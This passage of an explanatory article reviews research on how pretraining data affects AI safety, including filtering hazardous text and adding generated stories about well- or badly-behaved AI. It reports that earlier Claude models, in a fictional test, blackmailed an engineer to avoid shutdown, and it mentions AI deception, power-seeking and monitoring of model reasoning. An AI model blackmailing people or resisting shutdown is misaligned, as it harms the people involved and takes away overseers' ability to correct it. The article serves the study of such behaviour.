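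A model that has learned little about a subject can't easily make distinctions within it. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, for example, so a developer might struggle to allow one and block the other. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead puts a special token before hazardous sentences and trains the model on them. It reports that refusals are more precise when a model retains more knowledge of the hazardous subject. The method depends on the company controlling the token, so it doesn't suit models that anyone can download.

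### Stories about AI systems

Web text also describes AI systems, often as deceitful or hungry for power. If a later prompt tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may predict the behaviour that AI systems usually show in that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first, trained on ordinary web text, was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. They removed most discussion of AI from the second model's training data. They added generated documents, about 1 per cent of the total, to the data for the other two. In these documents, AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

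These documents were designed data. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety, each describing a situation with one acceptable and one harmful action. For every question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, including news stories, research papers and film plots. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action.

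| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents (%) | Questions without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The benefit of good examples carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Each question has two options, so random choices would score 50 per cent, and the 45 and 51 per cent in the table could come from models with hardly any preference. Removing discussion of AI did lower the rate of harmful choices, which suggests ordinary text about AI has some effect.

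All four models then had the same training in conversation, instructions and safety. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time and the ordinary model 34 per cent. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to correct, as with toxic text.

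Most of the benefit came without retraining from scratch. Adding good examples only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training gave a harmful-choice rate of 15.2 per cent after later training, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples were present throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points.

The researchers acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a poor substitute for acting over a long task with real tools. They trained each model only once, and their later training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading companies use. The safety examples in that later training were mostly about misuse by people, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking by AI. In a separate test, good examples in pretraining did not prevent a model from becoming broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of unsafe examples. The held-out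 questions came from the same model as the others and had the same form, so they are a fairly easy test of generalisation.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has tested a similar idea on its own models, using tasks that require them to act. In one fictional scenario, an AI agent learns that a company plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer responsible for the shutdown. Earlier Claude models often blackmailed the engineer. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic attributed this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival.

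The company's technical account is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, which fits this explanation. But they did not pretrain a model without stories about evil AI, so they have not shown that those stories caused the behaviour.

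Training a base model further on generated documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI characters reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a stage Tice and colleagues had not tested.

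The experiments also showed that a test can mislead when the training data resembles it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test and almost never failed it, but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the test. Examples of good conduct alone reduced harmful actions across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues report applying their methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

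Developers could still remove some text about AI. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out research that describes effective ways for an AI system to deceive people or sabotage their work. Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI made little further difference once they had added good examples, but they make an exception for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Adding stories about well-intentioned characters doesn't prevent a model from learning those details and using them if it later has a reason to.
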